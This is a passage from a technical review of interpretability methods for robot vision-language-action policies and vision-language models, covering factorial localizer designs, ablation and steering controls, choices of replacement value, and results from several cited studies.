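On the Object suite, π0.5 appears to ignore language when given random nouns, but random sentences reduce its successes by a third. An instruction with a random noun still describes picking something up and putting it somewhere, which is enough when the scene makes clear which object to move. A random sentence also removes the verb and structure, and it may disrupt the policy because it looks nothing like an instruction. Neither test shows whether the policy can use an object's name to choose between objects. Testing that requires a new name that refers to another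 object on the table.

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the instruction's tokens in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the probes recovered the newly named target almost perfectly. The name is therefore present in the policy's activations, though this is not very surprising because the probes read the tokens that contain it. Still, a component can respond selectively to the word "mug" in a robot that then picks up something else.

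Next, the study measured how much of the variation in these activations comes from the scene and how much from the target. It broke the activations down into 12 components, in the sense of shared patterns of activity, and fitted three models to each pattern. R²(S) is the share of variance that the scene alone explains, R²(T) the share that the target alone explains, and R²(ST) the share that both explain together. The unique contributions are

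scene = R²(ST) − R²(T)

target = R²(ST) − R²(S)

For example, if the scene explains 50% of the variance, the target explains 40% and together they explain 70%, 30% is unique to the scene and 20% is unique to the target. The remaining 20% could belong to either, because some targets appear in only some scenes. After robot training, the scene's unique share rose and the target's fell for all 12 patterns, at every layer analysed from layer 2 onwards.

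The combined model adds the effects of object and scene, so it has no term for a response to one object in one scene. This omission matters in robot policies, where Swann and colleagues found that most of their SAE features matched particular demonstrations. Such a feature responds to a combination, not to the object or the scene separately.

### Blocking the routes from picture and text

Another approach is to leave the inputs alone and cut the connections between them. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked attention at two stages. The first is while the policy reads its inputs, when picture and text tokens can exchange information. The second is while it generates actions, which can draw on both kinds of token. Each success rate below comes from 200 episodes:

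| Policy and blocked route | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, text to actions | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, between picture and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, both of the above | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| π0.5, picture to actions | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
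| OpenVLA, text to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, picture to actions | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

Blocking the route from text to actions made almost no difference to π0.5 on Goal, where it needs the instruction, probably because the picture tokens already contained information from the instruction. When the researchers stopped that information from reaching the picture tokens, success on Goal fell to 11.5%. A component at a picture token in π0.5 can therefore respond to the word "mug", and its position does not rule this out.

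OpenVLA has the opposite complication. Its text tokens come after the image tokens and can attend to them, so they carry visual information as well as language, and blocking the text tokens removes both.

The LIBERO-10 results show a limitation of the method. Blocking the exchange between picture and text reduced π0.5's success to zero, but blocking the text's route to the actions as well brought it back up to 71.5%. Text tokens that had never received the picture were probably an unfamiliar input that misled the action expert. The zero can't be taken as evidence that the tasks require the instruction, since the policy did far better when it had no obvious route to the instruction.

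Shi and colleagues also covered parts of the camera image. Replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's success by an average of 76 points and OpenVLA's by 48. Hiding the robot lowered OpenVLA's success even more, by 69 points. π0.5 was more sensitive to hiding the gripper than to hiding the rest of the arm. A component that seems to respond to mugs might therefore be responding to a gripper near a mug, which is another reason to keep the arm in the same place when comparing objects.

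### Removing objects from driving scenes

CVAA, a method for testing driving models from *What Do They See?* (2026), automates object removal. It uses inpainting to remove each detected object from a road scene in turn, and compares the model's output before and after. The method uses inpainting instead of black boxes or blurring because the model might react to the unfamiliar look of those edits rather than to the missing object.

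The study argues that any change in the output is then a response to the removed object and not to traces of the edit. This is only true if the edits are good, so *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) checked their quality. It compared two tools for editing still images with one for editing video, on a sample of 100 edited frames covering different cameras and object sizes. People viewed each edit beside the original and rated whether the object was gone, whether effects such as its shadow were gone, and whether the rest of the picture was intact.

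A model can pick up traces of editing that people miss, so two controls for inpainted photographs are also useful here. The researcher can inpaint a patch of empty road of the same size, and replace a cyclist with a parked scooter to see whether the model brakes for anything in that spot.

Removing an object also takes more work when testing a policy than when editing a single photograph. For one of its driving models, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* used 1,332 masks for 157 objects, or about 8.5 per object. A robot arm may have three cameras, and in a closed loop the policy receives new images after every movement. In simulation, researchers can avoid inpainting by deleting the object from the scene file.

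### A factorial design

Varying each influence on a component while holding the others constant separates their effects. A simple version uses two objects (mug and bowl), two positions (left and right), two scenes (the first and second table) and two instructions (one names the mug, the other the bowl). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, of which the demonstrations described at the start of this section contain only two.

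The effect of the object is the mean response over the eight combinations with a mug, minus the mean over the eight with a bowl. The other effects work the same way. Here are six invented components, each with a response of 8 when active and 0 otherwise:

| Component | Active when | Contrast in the demonstrations | Object | Position | Scene | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | A mug is in view | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
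| F | Something is on the left | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| G | The first table is in view | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| H | The instruction names the mug | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| J | A mug is in view and the instruction names it | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| K | All four match the mug demonstration | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All six show the same contrast in the demonstrations, so a localizer run only on the demonstrations would select all of them. The factorial design shows that only E depends on the mug alone.

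J and K show why the researcher also has to look at the individual combinations. J responds to the mug as a target, which could make it more interesting than E to someone studying how a robot chooses what to pick up. But a component that adds 4 for a mug and 4 for the word would have the same four effects, even though it responds at half strength when only one of the two is present and J does not respond at all. K has memorized a demonstration. With enough pictures, its object effect of 1 would be statistically significant, and a researcher who looked only at the p-value might report a weak preference for mugs.

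Comparing only two objects is not enough to support a claim about mugs. Adding a stapler, a third position, a third table and an instruction that names neither the mug nor the bowl gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, if the stapler replaces the mug or bowl in a third of them. These are still quick to run because measuring activations requires only single frames, not whole episodes. More tables would be better, since three are weak evidence about tables in general.

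Swapping the training positions of the mug and the bowl also helps, because each position is then familiar and only the pairing of object and position is new.

### Matching the movement

The researcher sets the object, position, scene and instruction, but the policy determines the movement. A component that tracks the upcoming reach could therefore seem to track the object, its position or the scene, depending on what the policy does. If the arm reaches for the object wherever it is, the component will seem to track position. If the arm reaches for the usual target on each table, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues, the component will seem to track the scene.

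It is better to match episodes by events, such as the start of the reach, first contact and the lift, than by time step. For GR00T N1.5, Grant and colleagues report an average length of 108 steps for Goal tasks and 303 for long ones, so step 100 is near the end of an average Goal episode but only a third of the way through a long one. The stage of the movement matters because ablating features early in an episode lowered this policy's success rate by about 30 points, compared with 14 in the middle or at the end.

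In simulation, the researcher can make the arm look exactly the same for every object by recording one reach and playing back the same arm positions with a mug, a bowl or a stapler where the reach ends. The policy receives the resulting frames, but its actions are not carried out. The playback should stop before contact, because a grip that fits a mug would miss a stapler. The policy may still output different actions for different objects, so the researcher should record those actions and compare frames for which they are similar. For a policy like π0.5, the researcher should use the same starting noise each time.

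The reverse test keeps the mug in view while the arm does something else. Changing the instruction is an unreliable way to produce this. In the simulated test by Jiang and colleagues, it redirected π0.5 about 13% of the time and GR00T N1.7 about 1% of the time. Researchers can instead create as many frames as they need by adding a mug to the background of a recording in which the arm picks up a bowl. If a component stays active for the background mug, its activity does not just reflect preparation to grasp the mug.

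### A policy without language

A policy that takes no instruction provides another control, because its behavior cannot be explained by language. Grant and colleagues included one such policy, ACT. Injecting activations into ACT left its actions identical down to the last bit, so the 0% override rate they report is not evidence that it resisted the injection. The result also doesn't show whether ACT ties its movements to places. Any such control first needs a check that the intervention changes the output.

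ACT also has a different design from the VLAs, and the study ran it on a different robot and different tasks. A closer control would be a second copy of the VLA, trained on the same demonstrations with every instruction left blank. The Object suite would suit this control because its scenes identify the task. Units in two separately trained networks do not correspond one to one, so the researcher would compare how many components pass the factorial test in each network, and how strongly. If the results are similar, the policy probably did not need object names during robot training to form those components. The components could still come from the captions used to train the original VLM.

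### Which results indicate an object-specific component

A component is a good candidate for a mug component if it responds more to mugs than to every other object tested, and by a similar amount across positions, scenes and instructions. The difference should remain when the arm makes the same movement in every condition, and when the mug is only in the background.

Real components will rarely give such clear results. The 16-combination design has eight pairs that differ only in the object. Suppose a component's response to the mug exceeds its response to the bowl by 6, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, 1 and 0 in those pairs. The average difference of 4 suggests a clear preference for the mug, even though two pairs show little or none. If the mug is on the right of the second table in both of those pairs, the preference may depend on where the policy saw mugs during training.

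A component may also respond weakly in an unfamiliar layout because the whole policy fails there. Moving objects can lower π0.5's success to 8%, so the weak response may mean only that the earlier layers are not working normally. The researcher can check by running the unmodified policy in each layout. If the policy easily picks up the mug on the right of the second table while the component stays inactive, the policy can evidently find that mug without the component.

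## Testing selected components by ablation and steering

A component can respond selectively to mugs without the model using that response (see the first section). Later layers may be unaffected by the component's output or get the same information from other components. To test whether the model uses the response, the researcher has to change the component's activity by ablation or steering (pushing it up or down) and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

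Damage to almost any part of a network can lower its performance, so the researcher also needs to ablate equal numbers of randomly chosen components and of low-activity components. The researcher should test each altered model on a target task that depends on the object, such as picking up a mug, and on off-target tasks that do not, such as picking up a bowl.

### Separating specific from general damage

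Suppose a researcher ablates 50 mug-selective components in a robot policy, then 50 random ones instead. Compared with the unmodified run, success falls by these numbers of percentage points:

| Ablated components | Mug task | Bowl task |
|---|---|---|
| Mug-selective | 40 | 15 |
| Random | 12 | 10 |

Ablating the selected components costs 25 points more on mugs than on bowls. Ablating random ones costs 2 points more, perhaps because the mug task is slightly harder. The specific damage is

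(40 − 15) − (12 − 10) = 23 points

If ablating the selected components had lowered the bowl task score by 38 points, the result would be 0, and the policy would appear to depend on them equally for both tasks.

The unmodified policy's success rates cancel out of this calculation, but the researcher still has to check them. If the policy succeeds on only 15% of bowl episodes before ablation, that rate can fall by at most 15 points, so the damage to the bowl task will look small whatever the researcher ablates.

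The calculation also requires many episodes because it combines the sampling errors of four success rates. With 100 independent episodes for each rate and rates near 50%, the standard error is 5 points for each rate and 10 points for the result, so the 95% interval around a result of 23 points runs from about 3 to 43. Using the same starting states in every condition usually narrows the interval.

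### Choosing components for comparison

Random components should come from the same layers as the selected ones. Ablating random units across the whole network can leave a model unable to answer, and almost any other ablation would look selective by comparison. Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, tried both kinds of random control in Qwen2-VL-72B. Ablating random units from the same layers as the selected units lowered accuracy on every test, while ablating the same number across the whole network often led to incoherent or empty responses.

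Random components may also be less active than the selected ones, so zeroing them changes less. Jin and colleagues controlled for this by matching the size of the change. When they scaled a selected SAE feature in π0.5's action expert down to 60% of its activity, success fell from 99% to 77%. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction reduced success to 89%, so an arbitrary disturbance of that size could account for 10 of the 22 percentage points. None of these edits had a clear effect in OpenVLA, so the comparison provides little evidence about that policy.

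The number of ablated components also matters, because ablating too many can hide the difference between selected and random components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that ablating the top 0.5% of units in language models had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar benchmark, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units ablated, the effects were 15.17% for the top units and 12.72% for random units.

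Components selected for another function are a useful control in addition to random ones. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) identified heads for eight functions, such as mathematical reasoning and recalling visual knowledge. Masking the heads for one function impaired that function more than masking random heads or heads for an unrelated function did.

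The same controls apply to image tokens. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues ablated 32 random tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of objects it identified fell only from 58.1% to 55.4%, whereas ablating the object's own tokens lowered it to 19.4%, as described earlier. The token counts do not match exactly, since an object in this dataset could cover from 2 to about 350 of the 576 patches, but the difference in identification is large.

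### What to put in a component's place

Choosing the replacement value for an ablation is much like choosing a baseline condition for a contrast. Suppose a component's activity is 12 for a photograph of a mug on a table, 11 for the same photograph with the mug removed, and 10 on average across many photographs. Setting it to zero changes its activity by 12, using the mean changes it by 2, and using the value from the matched control image changes it by 1. Only the last change isolates the mug's contribution, because zeroing also removes the 11 units of activity that remain when the mug is absent.

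Researchers have studied this problem for several years in language-model circuits, which are small groups of components that together perform a task. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component and can therefore act as a strong signal to later parts of the model. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers outside their normal range. In that study, more of the model had to be kept to maintain good performance when the remaining components were set to zero than when they were set to their mean values.

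Zeroing can also make a circuit seem to account for more of a model's prediction than it does. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components in a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zeros, but in only 3% when they came from a different input. According to the study, zeroing the rest of the model also removes components that work against the prediction. Researchers therefore cannot assume that zeroing always exaggerates a component's importance or always understates it.

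The choice between replacing with zero and replacing with the mean sometimes makes little difference. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) got nearly the same result from replacing weights in a small language model with zero as from replacing them with their overall mean, which was already close to zero. Zero is also a normal value for an SAE feature, since most features are inactive at any given moment.

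Replacing a component's activation with its mean keeps its typical activity and removes what varies between images. *Circuit Breaking* argues that this better represents missing information, because the mean is the best general guess when the actual value is unknown. But if a component is usually at either 0 or 20, later layers may never normally receive its mean of 10. The mean also depends on the images used to calculate it, so if 40% of them contain mugs, the replacement preserves part of the response to mugs. Averaging over control images avoids this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly averages over altered versions of its test inputs.

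A value from a matched control image has the opposite weakness, because it may remove too little. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes this as a partial ablation, since the replacement still depends on the original input and may reveal information about it. For example, if the control image shows the same kitchen without the mug, the component may still carry some evidence that a mug is likely. For a simulated robot, the researcher can get matched control images by rendering each frame twice, with and without the mug.

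An ablation is worth repeating with at least two replacement values, because the choice of value can affect the conclusions. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a method that ablates attention heads one at a time in GPT-2 small scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with values from other inputs and 0.753 with means.

### Word-selective units and reading

Honarmand and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a localizer can find components a VLM uses. They looked for a counterpart to the visual word form area, a brain region that is important for reading and often less active in people with dyslexia. Their localizer compared pictures of written words with a pooled set of scrambled words, faces and objects. They applied it to the gates in the language decoder's feed-forward layers. Each gate controls how much its unit passes on, so setting the gate to zero switches the unit off.

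The main reading test showed the model a string of letters and asked whether it was a real word. The researchers zeroed more and more of the top-ranked units until accuracy on 400 strings fell below 65%, their threshold for dyslexia. This took 6.89% of the units. They then tested the model on 100 new strings, on pattern-completion puzzles, and on a task that required matching a sentence to one of two pictures. The table shows the reported changes in accuracy, in per cent:

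| Ablated units | Reading | Puzzles | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-selective | −32 | No significant drop | +10 |
| Random, same layers | −21 | −21 | −13 |

With sentences as the off-target task, the specific damage is

(32 − (−10)) − (21 − 13) = 34 points

However, ablating the word-selective units lowered reading scores by only 11 points more than ablating random ones. The other 23 points come from the sentence task, where ablating random units lowered accuracy but ablating word-selective units raised it.

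Ablating word-selective units might spare other tasks because the units are less active when there are no words to read, so zeroing them changes little. That would be consistent with specialisation for reading. A useful control would ablate units that are equally quiet during the other tasks but do not prefer words. If reading survived, the preference for words would better explain why ablating word-selective units impairs reading.

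The evidence that the ablation did not affect puzzle performance is limited, because there were only twelve puzzles, each worth more than 8 points. The study repeated the ablation 20 times with different samples of localizer pictures, but this does not show how much the results would vary with different puzzles. On the reading test, some wrong answers were blank or garbled, so the drop in accuracy does not reflect only a failure to recognise words.

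The choice of layers may also have favoured a selective result. Ablating units in the image encoder, the part that connects it to the language model, or the decoder's attention layers impaired performance on the puzzles faster than it impaired reading. The researchers focused on the feed-forward layers because only those showed the expected pattern. Results from two other VLMs, Molmo-72B and Pixtral-12B, help address this concern. In both, ablating word-selective units significantly reduced reading performance but did not significantly change performance on the puzzles.

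### Driving and suppressing face units

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* suppresses the activity of selected units and also increases it. The study fine-tuned a model that takes video, sound and text, training units near each other on a simulated sheet of cortex to respond similarly. In the resulting model, Topo-Omni, face-selective units form clusters.

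To steer them, the researchers calculated

v = mean activity for faces − mean activity for all other categories

and added λv to the activity of the selected units. A positive λ drives the units towards their response to faces, and a negative λ suppresses that response. For example, suppose a unit averages 8 for faces and 3 for other categories, so v = 5. With λ = −1, its activity for a typical face falls from 8 to 3, its mean for the other categories. A more negative λ would push it below that level, which is more than just removing the response to faces.

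Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model identify nearly every stimulus as a face. Driving body, scene or object units had a similar but much weaker effect. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units reduced face identification almost to zero but largely preserved accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification almost intact.

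These are strong off-target results. Units for other categories are also a demanding control, because they are selective too and belong to the same image encoder. The experiments did not include a random-unit control. A researcher could add one by steering random units by the same amount and checking whether the model still reports a face.

Driving the other categories may have had a weaker effect partly because v was smaller for them. The localizer separated faces from other categories with a d′ (a measure of separation similar to Cohen's d) of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for bodies and scenes and 0.14 for objects. Using the same steering strength for every category would show whether the model depends less on its object units than on its face units.

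### When low-ranking units matter more

Jamaa and colleagues found little support for localizers in 11 language models and five VLMs. They used the localizers described earlier for mathematical reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs. In each model, they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t values, the 1% with the lowest, and 15 random sets of the same size. They then tested each ability on three benchmarks.

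Zeroing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did. On MATH, a benchmark of written mathematics problems, zeroing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than zeroing the top or random units. On all three belief benchmarks, the units selected for mathematics mattered more than those selected for understanding beliefs.

Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as those with the lowest activation, but a low t value does not imply low activation. A unit that averages 2 on hard arithmetic and 8 on easy arithmetic has a very low t value, even though it is active in both conditions. The bottom 1% therefore consists largely of units that respond more strongly to easy arithmetic, which a model may well need to solve mathematics problems. Units with low average activity in both conditions would have made a better control. The choice of control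 weakens the MATH result as evidence against localizers, but does not explain why the top units mattered no more than random ones.

The VLM results are less conclusive than the language-model results because they come from only five models. In a paired t-test with five models, the average difference must exceed about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences to be significant at the 0.05 level. The localizers contained only text, so the study did not test whether a VLM uses components selected with pictures.

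### Event features in robot policies

Jin and colleagues ranked SAE features in OpenVLA and π0.5 by how sharply their activity changed around events such as a grasp or a release, then edited one at a time. If h is the model's activation, z the feature's strength and d its direction, the edited activation is

h′ = h + (α − 1)zd

Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 0.7 keeps 70% of its strength. This edit doesn't change the rest of the activation, so it avoids the damage that the SAE's full reconstruction caused in OpenVLA.

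In OpenVLA's last layer, removing a top-ranked event feature lowered success by an average of 19.2 points across the four LIBERO suites, while removing a random active feature raised it by 0.7. The ranking therefore found features that affect the policy's success.

To test whether those features matter for particular tasks, the researchers sampled 30 LIBERO-10 events for each policy and suppressed each event's top feature, both on the task the event came from and on a different task. They set α to 0 in OpenVLA and 0.7 in π0.5, where removing a feature completely would have caused near-total failure.

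| Policy and task | Unmodified success | After suppression | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, target | 55.3% | 37.6% | 17.8 |
| OpenVLA, off-target | 57.6% | 40.2% | 17.3 |
| π0.5, target | 94.7% | 70.7% | 24.0 |
| π0.5, off-target | 97.6% | 70.7% | 26.9 |

The damage was almost the same on both kinds of task. The upper limit of the 95% interval for the extra drop on the target task is about 7 points for OpenVLA and less than 2 points for π0.5. The researchers selected these features for events rather than objects, so this is not a direct test of mug-selective components, but it shows why the off-target task for a mug component should also require a grasp.

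The length of an ablation also matters. On 12 tasks, starting from states where π0.5 normally succeeded, suppressing a selected feature for the whole episode reduced success to 16.7%. Suppressing it for about the last 30 steps before the task would normally finish left success at 71.1%, compared with 91.7% for a random feature. A long ablation can lead the robot into situations it rarely encounters, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to the feature's usual role. For a mug component, it makes sense to limit the ablation to the reach and use the same duration on the off-target task.

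Steering experiments on robots also need random controls. In π0.5, amplifying one selected feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, but amplifying a randomly sampled feature on another task raised the lift by 6.1 cm. In a follow-up with new starting states, amplifying one selected feature raised the lift of a bowl by 2.2 cm more than amplifying a random feature did. Amplifying another made the robot lift a milk carton higher than in the unmodified run, but no higher than with a random feature. Amplifying the bowl feature did not increase the lift when the robot received an unrelated instruction. The feature could adjust a movement the robot was already making, but there was no evidence that it could start one.

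### Why the results disagree

AlKhamissi and Schrimpf both co-authored the dyslexia, Topo-Omni and Jamaa studies, so the disagreement is not simply between rival laboratories, and the two favourable results are not independent.

Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their stimulus sets were too narrow. With only ten stories per condition, the belief localizer could produce strong preferences by chance, but this is less likely for the mathematics localizer, which had 100 problems per condition. Those problems included only addition and subtraction, though, while the benchmarks also covered topics such as geometry and algebra. The word and face localizers were much closer to the tasks that followed. Running a narrow and a broad localizer on the same model, with the same ablation and benchmarks, would show how much the range of stimuli matters.

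Redundancy is another possible reason why ablating selected components has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* studies backup components in transformers that compensate when others are removed. Redundancy could also explain why many of Grant and colleagues' ablations of single robot features had no effect. In the vision-language part of π0.5, removing one top-ranked feature lowered success by an average of at most 2.8 points at any layer tested. Removing 16 random features at the first layer lowered it by 15.5 to 89.8 points, depending on the suite. The larger drop could reflect redundancy, or just the greater disturbance from removing 16 features together.

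Removing 16 features from layer 16 of the same part had almost no effect, but probably for a different reason, since changes that late can affect only a few of the action expert's layers. Before attributing a null result to redundancy, a researcher should check that a larger change at the same place can affect the output. If it can, the next step is to ablate components separately and together. If removing A lowers the score by 2 points, removing B lowers it by 3 and removing both lowers it by 40, each component may be compensating for the loss of the other.

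Suppressing event features in robots harmed performance equally on target and off-target tasks, which redundancy does not explain. Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these features serve movements common to most tasks, such as reaching and grasping. The equal drops support this, but both tasks in each comparison involved manipulating objects. A stronger test would include a task without grasping, where suppressing a feature that serves grasping should do much less damage.

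Something similar could explain why the mathematics units mattered for understanding beliefs. Their localizer was meant to find units like those in the brain's multiple-demand network, and such units should affect more than mathematics. But they should also have mattered more than random units on the mathematics benchmarks, and they did not.

The choice of units may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Jamaa and colleagues ablated the outputs of whole transformer layers, which combine each layer's own contribution with information from all the earlier layers. Zeroing a gate in a feed-forward layer, as in the dyslexia study, removes only that unit's contribution. But AlKhamissi and colleagues also used layer outputs when they found units important for language, so a localizer can still work on them.

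The list of SAE features to test can depend on how the SAE was trained. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, at most two of the top five features matched between any two SAEs. Even so, removing the top features from each of three SAEs in π0.5's action expert consistently lowered success, by an average of 67 to 89 points.
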